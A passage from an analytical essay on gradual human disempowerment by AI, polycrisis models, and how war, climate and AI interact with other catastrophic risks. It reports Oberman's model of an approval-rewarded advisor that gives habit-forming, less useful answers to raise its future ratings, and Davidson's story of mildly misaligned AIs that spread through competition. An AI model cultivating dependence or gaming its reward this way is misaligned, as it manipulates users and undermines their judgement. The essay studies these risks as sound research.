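5. Eventually people will have too little influence left to reverse the change, and a permanent loss of this kind is an existential catastrophe.

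All of this could happen without an AI seeking power or deceiving anyone, and without anyone abolishing elections or taking away people's money. People exert influence deliberately when they vote and shop, but they also have influence because little gets done without them, which is why a general strike is harder for a government to ignore than a petition.

People's influence over the economy comes mostly from work, which earns them roughly half of the world's income. Firms make what people with wages will buy. If AI did most of the work, more income would go to whoever controlled the AI, and firms would have more reason to produce for one another and for governments. Managers would also hand decisions over to AI because waiting for a person takes time, as in Critch's production web. People could still buy things, but their purchases would affect less of what the economy produces.

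Culture has also depended on people, because until recently only they could create songs, slogans and ideologies and pass them on. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would therefore tend to die out. AI can write, sing, argue and keep people company at very little cost, so an idea could spread widely without being good for any human group. One such idea might be that keeping people in charge is backward and selfish. Companies that had already automated would have a strong incentive to promote it.

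The state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers who treat them badly risk losing revenue or facing a mutiny. A government funded by taxes from AI companies, with automated offices and police, would be less exposed to these risks. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

Suppose voters in such a country demanded a limit on automation. The automated companies would be the government's main source of revenue, and they could pay for a campaign against the limit. AI-made news and entertainment could make the limit's supporters look foolish. If the limit didn't pass, people would have even less income and influence for another attempt. A strike wouldn't help workers whose labor nobody needed, and automated police could put down a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think that the process could even end in human extinction, since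 keeping people alive and well takes a lot of land and energy that an economy that no longer serves them might use for something else.

Reinforcement can also work in people's favour. Wages pay for unions and political parties, which press governments to protect wages, and many democracies work roughly this way now. Because reinforcement can run in either direction, the argument holds only if AI weakens people's position in one of the three domains faster than the other two can repair it. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate either speed.

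### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues' best precedent is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from natural resources and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Saudi Arabia, for instance, has no elected national legislature and doesn't tax its citizens' wages. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, reported in 2011 that relying on resources didn't generally make them more authoritarian.

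Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so today's democracies with strong institutions may also survive a change in where government revenue comes from. However, Norway still needed its teachers, builders and nurses, most of whom paid income tax, whereas AI might replace such workers.

The comparison with oil is weaker as evidence that everyone would lose influence. Oil gave Gulf rulers more control over their countries, and many of their citizens receive free health care and well-paid government jobs. If AI had the same effect, a few people would become extremely powerful and the rest would depend on their generosity.

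### A model of growing reliance

People can also give up influence one decision at a time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way without help. The driver still wants to reach the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

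Let ε be the share of decisions in which a person does what the advice says. In Oberman's model, it changes from one round to the next like this:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η measures how strongly each round of advice builds reliance, and δ measures how quickly it fades. The share of decisions the person still makes independently is (1 − εₜ), so reliance grows more slowly as this share shrinks.

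If η and δ stay constant, reliance settles where the amount gained in each round equals the amount lost, which means η(1 − ε) = δε, or

ε = η/(η + δ)

If reliance grows and fades at the same rate of 5% a round, the person ends up following the advice half the time. This rises to 83% if reliance fades at only 1% a round, and to 98% at 0.1%. It reaches 100% only if reliance never fades. The starting point doesn't affect the result, so a month without the assistant would only delay it.

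Oberman leaves out the possibility that people lose the skill of deciding for themselves. A simple way to include it is to suppose that people recover their independence only through practice, and to replace δ with d(1 − ε). Reliance then changes in each round by

(1 − ε)(η − dε)

Reliance now settles at η/d if η is smaller than d, and otherwise climbs to 100%. If d is 5%, an η of 2.5% leads to 50% reliance and an η of 5% to complete reliance. Recovery is also much slower, because a heavily reliant person has few decisions left to practise on. If the advice stopped building reliance altogether, someone at 99% would at first regain independence a hundred times more slowly than in the original model.

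Flattering or engaging answers can raise the rate η. Oberman considers an advisor that is rewarded for approval and whose more reliant users give it higher ratings. If its reward gives enough weight to the future, its best strategy is to give less useful but more habit-forming answers, which lower its ratings slightly now but raise them later. A company that measures success by how often people return could train such an advisor without meaning to.

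An assistant that knows the roads may get people where they want to go more often than they would manage alone, so high reliance isn't always a loss. The model also leaves out the common case where people learn something from advice and then do something else. A driver might guess from a strange detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model also describes only one person and one advisor. Nobody has measured η and δ for whole societies, where rivals may punish anyone who takes the time to decide independently.

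### People who fight back

The fading term in Oberman's equation is a stabilising feedback. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that both portray society as sliding towards disaster while people look on. He thinks a smooth decline is unlikely because people who lose their jobs or freedom to a technology usually organise against it.

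Predictions can also change what they predict. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A forecast that humanity will lose control could instead help prevent that loss by persuading people to act in time. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough, possibly before the breakthrough happens.

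He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and worker protection, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of companies, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a global and permanent loss of human influence, which would require all these systems to fail.

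Jedlička is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, though their governments respond with more of it. But Jedlička is right that neither scenario explains when resistance would succeed. Past resistance to machines had mixed results. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 were more successful. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines didn't return on the old scale.

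The Hollywood writers were on strike for 148 days and won a promise that studios wouldn't require them to use AI. They could win because the studios needed scripts that only they could write. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage, so resistance is likely to work best while AI is still a poor substitute for people, but at that stage many may not yet see a reason to resist.

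Countries that resist automation alone face a similar difficulty. A state could preserve its citizens' influence by protecting human jobs and officials if its rivals left it alone. But if automation gave those rivals a large economic or military advantage, the state might have to copy them. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong this pressure would be, and he presents his mechanisms as possibilities rather than a forecast. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that societies that corrected themselves in the past may fail to do so against a more intelligent AI. Open conflict could itself be a catastrophe.

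### Who would own the machines?

Economists tend to ask why people would lose power to machines they own. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, expects AI to be widely distributed because people can already copy good models cheaply. He observes that an individual would have almost no bargaining power if the rest of society united against them, but societies rarely unite to exploit ordinary individuals. He thinks the danger would come from AIs colluding against humans, and he sees no good argument that American and Chinese AIs would do so. He also questions whether humans were ever in control.

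The argument that humans could gradually lose influence doesn't depend on collusion. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 because tractors and lorries were cheaper. Checks and balances protect a group less well when no side needs that group. But people, unlike horses, can vote and own shares, so much depends on how well votes and shares would protect them.

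In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that ownership would protect some people very well. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if they did, companies could copy AIs so easily that wages might fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. With that much money, people would still decide what culture to pay for. Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that culture could become more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people productive, but he thinks the success of people who avoid harmful content would encourage others to copy them.

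Davidson acknowledges that ownership is very unequal. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the poorer half of the world's adults earn about 8% of global income and own about 2% of global wealth. If wages disappeared and all wealth earned the same return, their share of income would fall to about 2%. Davidson therefore expects extreme concentration of power among humans. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times more likely than a future in which AI is aligned and all humans lose power anyway.

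Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who doubts that owning capital would keep people in control. When an economy changes completely, investors have to move their money into the right new businesses, and many don't. Britain's great landowners were among its richest people in 1800 but gradually lost their dominance to people who ran factories, banks and shipping lines. People living on investments would also depend more on the state to protect their property. If nobody wanted to hire them, those who lost their savings couldn't fall back on work.

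Legal ownership does not guarantee control either. British tax officials work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how the government spends the taxes they collect. Monarchs accepted this smaller role only after Parliament had executed one king and replaced another. If powerful people gave up control to AI only after a similar struggle, it would be hard to call the process gradual.

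Davidson's sharpest criticism is that the argument isn't concrete. He can't see how competition would strip power from the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of AI companies, who could all ask a truthful AI what was about to happen. There are few of them, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Critch and Christiano have much the same dispute over aligned advisers. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument add that an AI may serve an institution rather than the person who nominally leads it. A government's AI might refuse to help a president weaken the government, and many citizens would want it to refuse.

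Davidson himself gives a more concrete story, in which about 20 companies develop advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Some AIs sometimes pursue pointless projects of their own, but using them gives people a big advantage over their competitors, so the practice spreads and people come to believe it is fine. Those who worry about the future start fewer companies and lose influence. Most customers prefer an AI that doesn't nag them about the long term, and companies provide one. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, but it depends on AI being somewhat misaligned and staying that way. He doubts the misalignment would last, because people could set millions of AIs to work on the problem.

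He also thinks people could respond to a gradual danger as it appeared, with help from AI. That hope is reasonable if they notice the danger while they still have the influence to address it.

### Jobs and public opinion in 2026

AI's early effects on employment may appear first among young workers, since a firm can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss experienced staff. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

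These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different countries and a gap can open for young people in some jobs without showing up in overall hiring. The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every bad year in the youth job market. Comparing exposed workers with their peers helps separate the effects of AI from those of a general slowdown, but exposed jobs may have suffered for other reasons, such as companies hiring too many programmers a few years earlier.

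Even the American figure is weak evidence about disempowerment so far. A young person who can't find work as a programmer may find another job, and can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns a time when AI can replace people in nearly every role, so modest effects in 2026 neither confirm nor refute it. It would be more worrying if the gap grew and spread to older workers and other occupations, especially if wages' share of income also shrank.

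Public opinion offers some support for Jedlička. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. But disapproval is a stabilising feedback only if it grows as AI advances and changes what companies and governments do. The poll didn't measure how much people would give up for a slower pace, and someone worried about AI may still use it every day because their colleagues do.

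### How to measure a loss of influence

Accumulating harms are hard to observe even in one person. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be kind and reasonable, and would pass a safety test, while the conversations together make the person more suspicious. If the person turns out to be isolated, the assistant may have caused the isolation, or the isolation may have led the person to use the assistant. Researchers can't assume the effect is harmful either, since people who used AI companions over a week reported feeling less lonely straight afterwards.

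For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy, culture and government AI takes over. These figures would be useful but easy to misread. Computers already do nearly all the world's arithmetic, for example, and people don't generally feel disempowered by that. A more informative test would be whether outcomes still change when people want something different.

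Political scientists have tried for decades to measure the public's influence on policy. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with what the public wanted, and reported that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, so average citizens often get their way. Repeating such studies as governments automate could show whether policy is becoming less responsive to the public. The 2014 result is also a reason to take Cowen's question seriously, since a loss of influence is hard to detect if people had little to begin with.

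Researchers could record what share of spending people control in practice, including how often owners overrule an AI that manages their money and what happens when they do. Governments could publish the share of their revenue that comes from taxes on work. Researchers could also withdraw AI advice from randomly chosen volunteers and measure how quickly the volunteers' own judgement recovers, which would give a rough estimate of δ.

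Reversibility is harder to measure and matters more, because the argument is about a loss that people can't undo. An organisation such as a hospital or tax office could test it by turning off its AI for a few days each year, with safeguards, to see whether staff can still do the work and catch mistakes. Legislatures will provide a less controlled test when they restrict AI systems that large parts of the economy depend on. If they repeatedly pass popular limits and then abandon them because nobody can manage without the systems, people will have lost influence, even if most still have jobs and all can vote.

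## How hazards from different sources combine

A hospital whose staff can't work without AI may run smoothly for years, until a cyberattack disables the AI during an epidemic. The dependence, the attack and the epidemic have different sources, and each would do less harm without the others. Research on polycrisis tries to explain how such combinations arise. Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and four co-authors published the field's best-known causal model in 2024.

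### Stresses, triggers and crises

The model starts with a single system, such as finance or food. A stress is a slow process, such as growing debt, that weakens the system's stabilising feedback. A trigger is a sudden event, such as a bankruptcy, that is usually local and hard to predict. If the system is pictured as a ball in a valley, stress makes the valley shallower and the trigger pushes the ball. A crisis is the harmful period after the ball leaves the valley and before it settles in another or rolls back.

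Lawrence and his co-authors multiply stress by trigger instead of adding them because they think a crisis needs both. For example, a large bankruptcy does limited damage to a sound banking system, and an unsound system can survive for years if no large shock hits it.

People can still be vulnerable or suffering after a crisis ends. If the ball rolls back into a valley that is still shallow, the next trigger can start another crisis. The ball can also settle in a deep valley that is terrible to live in. Slavery caused immense suffering for centuries, but in this model it was a stable condition rather than a crisis.

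Stresses, triggers and crises in one system can affect those in another along six paths:

| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| One stress weakens two systems | An ageing population strains hospitals and shrinks the workforce |
| One trigger starts two crises | Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted supplies of both energy and food |
| Two stresses worsen each other | Hungry families can't pay for schooling, so they stay poor and hungry |
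| A stress in one system creates a trigger in another | A warmer climate brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, and a virus crosses over |
| A crisis adds a stress or trigger elsewhere | Governments spent heavily to relieve the COVID-19 pandemic, which contributed to inflation |
| Two crises change each other's course | A war diverts money from climate policy, while drought intensifies the fighting |

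Some of these paths run one way, and others form loops. In one of the model's loops, economic turmoil brings to power a nationalist leader who cuts trade and blames foreigners for the further turmoil that results. Loops are harder to stop because a government may be unable to fix either problem until it has fixed the other.

The six paths are useful for forming hypotheses, but they don't show how strong a particular connection is. Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis*, scanned 2,299 publications and analysed the 59 most relevant. They found broad agreement that the crises are entangled, but much less research on how. The World Economic Forum publishes maps of connected risks, but these draw on surveys about which risks are likely to occur together, which doesn't show that one causes another.

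The model also treats an event as a crisis only if it causes actual harm, which excludes the Cuban missile crisis. This makes crises easier to count, but it leaves out near misses, which are most of the evidence about nuclear war.

### Food, oil and credit in 2008

The polycrisis model developed from an earlier one in *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015), which argued that three global trends make crises in separate systems more likely to happen at the same time. The world economy has grown nearly 20-fold since the 1950s, which strains natural systems. Connections between people, firms and machines have become denser and faster. Technologies and institutions have also become more alike, which makes them easier to connect, and connecting them makes them even more alike.

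"Synchronous Failure" describes three patterns of crisis. In a "long fuse big bang", stress builds up slowly until it exceeds the system's capacity to cope, and then the system changes abruptly. In "simultaneous stresses", several pressures act on one system. Sometimes the crisis happens only if all of them are present. An outbreak of malaria, for example, needs both the parasite and the mosquito, so removing either prevents it. In other cases, any one of the pressures would be enough to cause the crisis. A "ramifying cascade" is a shock that spreads through a network, as in the Iberian blackout.

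Homer-Dixon and colleagues use the events of 2008 to illustrate how hazards combine. Two decades of easy credit had fed rapid growth, especially in Asia, which raised demand for oil while output from many old fields was falling. With little spare supply, the price of a barrel climbed from $90 in January to nearly $150 by the middle of the year. Cheap fuel had earlier encouraged Americans to buy houses a long drive from work, often with mortgages they could barely afford. Banks had turned those mortgages into securities whose risks few buyers understood.

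In June 2008 the American price of petrol passed $4 a gallon. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest that this made the distant suburbs unaffordable, so more people defaulted on their mortgages and the securities backed by those mortgages lost value. In September the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Banks and firms that couldn't tell whether their partners were solvent stopped dealing with them, and world trade shrank.

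Food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Farms need fuel and fertiliser, so expensive energy made food more expensive to grow, and also encouraged farmers to grow crops for fuel instead. Grain stocks were low when drought struck Australia. Then India, Vietnam, Brazil and others banned some food exports, which pushed prices higher, and riots broke out in dozens of poor countries.

The connection between oil and food is well supported, but the one between petrol and the banks is weaker, because American house prices peaked in 2006 and the investment bank Bear Stearns had to be rescued in March 2008, three months before petrol reached $4. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about the trigger, but they cite evidence that in several cities house prices fell more, and foreclosures were more common, where commutes were longer. Fuel costs may therefore have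 deepened the housing crash without starting it.

They also propose that the energy system synchronises crises in general, partly because cheap oil is running down. The claim about oil has held up less well, because American shale oil turned out to be far more plentiful than most people expected in 2008.

Connections between the three systems also helped end the emergency. The financial crash reduced demand for oil so sharply that its price fell by nearly $100 a barrel in about three months, and food became cheaper too. High prices had already encouraged farmers to plant more, and production in the main wheat- and maize-exporting countries rose by 25% to 30% the following year.

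### The arithmetic of coincidence

Suppose a severe pandemic and a major war each have a 10% chance of happening in a given decade. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and the chance of both is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If they always coincide, the chance of at least one and the chance of both are each 10%.

| | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one** | 19% | 10% |
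| **Both** | 1% | 10% |

If either disaster alone could destroy a society, the chance of at least one occurring matters most. The society is then safer if the disasters tend to coincide, because fewer decades contain a disaster. The chance of both occurring together matters most if the society could survive a war or a pandemic but not both at once, for example because the war would destroy the hospitals needed to treat the sick. In that case, the tendency to coincide makes the danger ten times greater.

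Most real cases lie somewhere between. Let a be the chance that one disaster alone leads to collapse, b the chance that the two together do, and q the chance that both happen. The chance of exactly one is 2(0.1 − q), so the total risk of collapse is

2(0.1 − q)a + qb = 0.2a + q(b − 2a)

If each disaster's probability stays the same, more frequent coincidence raises the total risk of collapse only if two disasters together are more than twice as likely to cause collapse as one alone. Suppose each of two disasters has a 10% chance of happening, and that one alone leads to collapse 1% of the time and both together 20% of the time. The total risk is then 0.38% if the disasters are independent and 2% if they always coincide. If one alone leads to collapse 50% of the time and both together 75% of the time, the total risk is 9.75% if they are independent and 7.5% if they always coincide.

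This calculation holds the chance of each disaster at 10%, but if one disaster helps to cause the other, the other becomes more likely overall. Suppose war raises the chance of a pandemic from 10% to 30%. The chance of both triples to 3%, and the overall chance of a pandemic rises to 12%, while the chance of at least one disaster stays at 19%. Two disasters that tend to occur in the same decade without one causing the other may therefore be less dangerous than they look, because the overlap lowers the chance of at least one disaster. That chance does not fall in the example where war causes pandemics.

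### Great-power war as a risk factor

War can raise the chance of many other disasters, which makes it awkward to list beside them. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord calls such a thing an existential risk factor. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines this as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as something that decreases it. In *Risks from great power conflicts*, Tse (2018) compares war between great powers to tobacco, which contributes to many causes of death.

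Ord measures a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor were as low as possible. Suppose the risk over a century is 6% if great powers fight and 2% if they don't, and there is a 25% chance that they will. The total risk is then 3%. Ruling out war would lower it to 2%, so the possibility of war contributes one percentage point.

Ord guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk this century would disappear if everyone knew that the great powers wouldn't fight. He puts the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is roughly 1.7 percentage points. He assigns only about 0.1% each to nuclear war and climate change as direct causes of existential catastrophe. Much of the 1.7 points comes from what states do when they fear a war, such as developing new weapons in secret and refusing to cooperate on other dangers.

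Researchers can't measure the existential risk from war the way doctors measure the risks of smoking, because they don't have many centuries with war and many without to compare. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century between 0.05% and 2%, a 40-fold range.

Contributions measured this way also can't be added up. If a catastrophe with a 2% chance needs both a war and an engineered virus, removing either would prevent it, so each contributes the full 2%, and their sum is twice the actual risk. This doesn't matter to someone choosing what to work on, but a pie chart of existential risk by source would be badly misleading.

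Great-power war looks more likely than it did when Ord finished *The Precipice*. He had written that such a war within the decade seemed "almost unthinkable". In *The Precipice Revisited*, he concludes that Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought the nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war, and he expects their arsenals to grow. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Ord had estimated the direct risk from nuclear war as low partly because no known mechanism leads from a war with today's arsenals to human extinction. That reason would be weaker if the arsenals became much larger.

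### The dispute over climate change

Climate change may be another risk factor, though researchers disagree about how strong it is. Ord points out that emissions are well below the worst pathway scientists used to consider. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes reduce the direct existential risk, most of which lay in the extreme cases.

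Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists have nevertheless studied the worst outcomes of climate change too little. Like Arnscheidt and colleagues, they worry mainly about indirect effects, and about a warmer world being less able to recover from another disaster. John Halstead disagrees, and in *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022) he estimated the indirect existential risk from climate change at around 1 in 100,000.

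Food is central to the disagreement. World cereal yields have almost doubled since 1980 while the planet warmed. Sceptics expect better farming to outpace the losses from further warming. Many studies put those losses at no more than about 20% for major crops, even at 5°C of warming. Sceptics accept that poor countries could suffer famines but don't see how the world's food supply could collapse.

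That reply works better for average harvests than for sudden shocks. In 2008 food prices soared because stocks were low and governments panicked, although world harvests weren't especially bad. A drought in several major farming regions at once could provoke a much stronger reaction. But the 2008 crisis killed nowhere near 10% of humanity, and trade and planting recovered within a year or two.

The evidence on war also supports a moderate view. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned 11 experts, including some who had publicly disagreed with one another. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict over the previous century. They considered poverty and weak government more important, but expected climate's influence to grow with warming. Most of these conflicts were civil wars,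 however, which tell us little about whether a hotter climate would cause conflict between nuclear powers.

Part of the dispute is about how to classify deaths. If drought helps to start a war and the war kills millions, one researcher will count the deaths under climate and another under war. Ord's measure avoids this problem because it is the amount by which total risk would fall without further warming. Researchers still have to estimate that amount, which depends mostly on how likely further warming is to cause a great-power war that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

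### When the cooling stops

Solar geoengineering, one proposed remedy for global warming, would create a latent risk of rapid warming, which researchers call termination shock. Aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The particles fall out within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so people would have to keep spraying. If the particles were offsetting 1°C of warming and the flights stopped for good, most of that warming could return within one or two decades, at two to four times the present rate of about 0.27°C a decade.

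The more warming the particles were offsetting, the worse the shock would be if the flights stopped. Until then it would harm nobody, and the world might look safer than it would have without the flights.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that governments could fairly easily guard against an accidental stop to solar geoengineering. The aircraft would be cheap by the standards of large states, several countries could keep spares, and they would have some months to resume before temperatures rose much. A strike, a change of government or the loss of one airbase therefore wouldn't be enough to cause rapid warming.

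A disaster large enough to stop every country's geoengineering flights would end the cooling they provide. Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described this case in 2013 as a "double catastrophe". A war or pandemic brings down the industries that support the flights, and rapid warming then hits farmers who have already lost their fuel, fertiliser and foreign suppliers. Because the first disaster would cause the second, survivors of the worst wars and pandemics would nearly always face both.

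Geoengineering would make the world safer as long as industrial civilisation lasts but more dangerous if a collapse ended the cooling, so the case for it depends partly on how likely a collapse is from other causes. Survivors would face the returning warming with little time to adapt. Without geoengineering, they would already be living in the hotter climate, but would have had longer to adjust to it. Keeping the cooling small and cutting emissions would reduce the risk, because less warming would return if the cooling stopped.

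### AI and older hazards

AI can change how likely a hazard is without directly causing any deaths. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 differs considerably across nuclear weapons, biology and cryptography.

The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't rule out using AI to interpret warnings or advise the people who decide. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered. One model that was restrained in open-ended games escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

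The effect of the deadline is the most worrying result, since a leader warned of a missile attack may have only minutes to respond. But the models are now old, no real cities were at stake, and the games didn't test what an officer would do with the models' advice. The study is a good reason to keep such models away from crisis decisions, though it is poor evidence about how likely a nuclear war is.

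In biology, AI has made expert knowledge much easier to obtain. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), which asks about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of questions correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Ord worries that AI will enlarge the group of people who could make a dangerous pathogen. If one person in a million would want to make one, a group of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a group of a million has a 63% chance.

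But answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. In a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The trial also used models that are now more than a year old and didn't test people who already had some training.

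AI's effect on cryptography became a public issue only recently. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) concerns weaknesses that the two companies' AI systems found and that the companies reported to the US government. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause in the research.

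The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would mainly delay the people who want to repair the weaknesses. The companies' restrictions could still gain some time if rivals aren't already close to the same results.

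Cryptography protects bank transfers, software updates and military messages, often with the same few methods. A serious flaw in one of these methods would be a common-cause failure that could disrupt many systems that depend on one another. It would also activate a latent risk, because anyone who has stored copies of messages encrypted with that method could then read them. Nothing the companies have made public shows that a failure on this scale is near.

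### Interactions that lower the risk

Some interactions between hazards reduce harm, which lists of dangerous combinations can obscure. The 2008 financial crash made food cheaper, and rivalry between states might help in a pandemic if their governments try different policies and one of them works. AI can strengthen defenders as well as attackers, and researchers who consider only how it helps attackers will overestimate the risk.

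Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out dangerous requests. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned proteins could get past it. They warned the companies before publishing and helped improve the software, which then caught an average of 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work.

Whether AI lowers the overall risk depends on whether it helps defenders more than attackers. If it triples attempted attacks from 10 to 30 and raises the share that defenders stop from 50% to 90%, successful attacks fall from five to three. If defenders stop only 80%, successful attacks rise to six. These counts are most informative about attacks that do limited damage, such as fraud. A lower count is less reassuring for engineered pandemics, where a single success could be a catastrophe.

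A defence helps only the people who have installed it, and attackers can look for those who haven't. An AI system might find a flaw in an encryption method within days, but replacing the method takes years. In 2022, for example, the US government set a target of 2035 for moving its own systems to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

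## Objections to systems-level explanations of catastrophe

Daniel Schmachtenberger, co-founder of the Civilization Research Institute, is the best-known proponent of the metacrisis thesis, largely through long video interviews. The thesis holds that the main global risks share a few underlying causes. He thinks that addressing one danger at a time, such as by replacing a weak encryption method or improving the screening of DNA orders, can only delay catastrophe. His thesis is the most sweeping of the systems-level claims, so it is a good one to test the objections on.

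### Two causes for every danger

In Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, Schmachtenberger traces every catastrophic risk that people create to two causes, which he calls generator functions. One is rivalry multiplied by technology. People have always tried to win at one another's expense, but spears and muskets limited the damage they could do. Nuclear weapons or engineered viruses may do so much damage that the winners lose too.

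The other cause is that built systems consume the living systems that support them. Soils, fisheries and forests are complex systems that repair themselves, up to a point, while cities and factories are complicated in the way a jet engine is and don't. Industry depletes materials in one place and builds up waste in another, and both the built and the living systems become more fragile.

The cod fishery off Newfoundland illustrates both causes. Each fleet had good reason to catch the fish before its rivals did, and factory trawlers with sonar caught cod faster than they could breed. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. By 1992 so few cod remained that Canada closed the fishery, and some 30,000 people lost their work. Schmachtenberger fears the same outcome for things that nobody can live without. His argument runs roughly as follows:

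1. Groups that compete gain an advantage over groups that hold back, so rivalry persists.
2. Technology keeps increasing the harm that rivals can do, and nobody can un-invent it.
3. Built systems keep growing by depleting the natural systems they depend on.
4. The Earth and its societies can absorb only a limited amount of harm.
5. A civilisation that leaves rivalry and depletion in place will therefore destroy itself sooner or later, even if it deals with many dangers one by one.

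The first premise describes a multipolar trap, and the third resembles Manheim's worry about growing fragility. Schmachtenberger adds that these processes lie behind all the dangers and that the result is certain. He thinks the underlying problem is that science has taught people how to do almost anything, while ethics offers no equally solid guide to what they should do. Without such a guide, people do whatever beats their rivals.

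Not all catastrophic risks come from rivalry or depletion. In Bostrom's strangelet scenario, a physics experiment destroys the planet without either, and someone who wants everybody dead isn't competing for anything. Schmachtenberger himself writes "almost all" in Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors*. Nor does rivalry make catastrophe certain, because rivals sometimes have good reason to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, racing without limit stops being stable once the shared risk is high enough. These objections still leave a more modest claim, that new dangers will keep appearing as long as people can profit by creating them.

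### Breakdown, control or a third way

An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards, like a valley for a rolling ball. Schmachtenberger thinks the world is heading for one of two bad attractors. In the first, rivalry continues until war, ecological damage or a runaway technology causes civilisation to collapse. In the second, a government becomes strong enough to stop all dangerous rivalry, which would require watching nearly everyone, and then keeps that power permanently.

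Trying to avoid one of these outcomes can make the other more likely. Surveillance can seem reasonable to people who fear collapse, while those who fear tyranny have a reason to leave firms and states alone. Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world, effective surveillance and strong global governance, face this difficulty.

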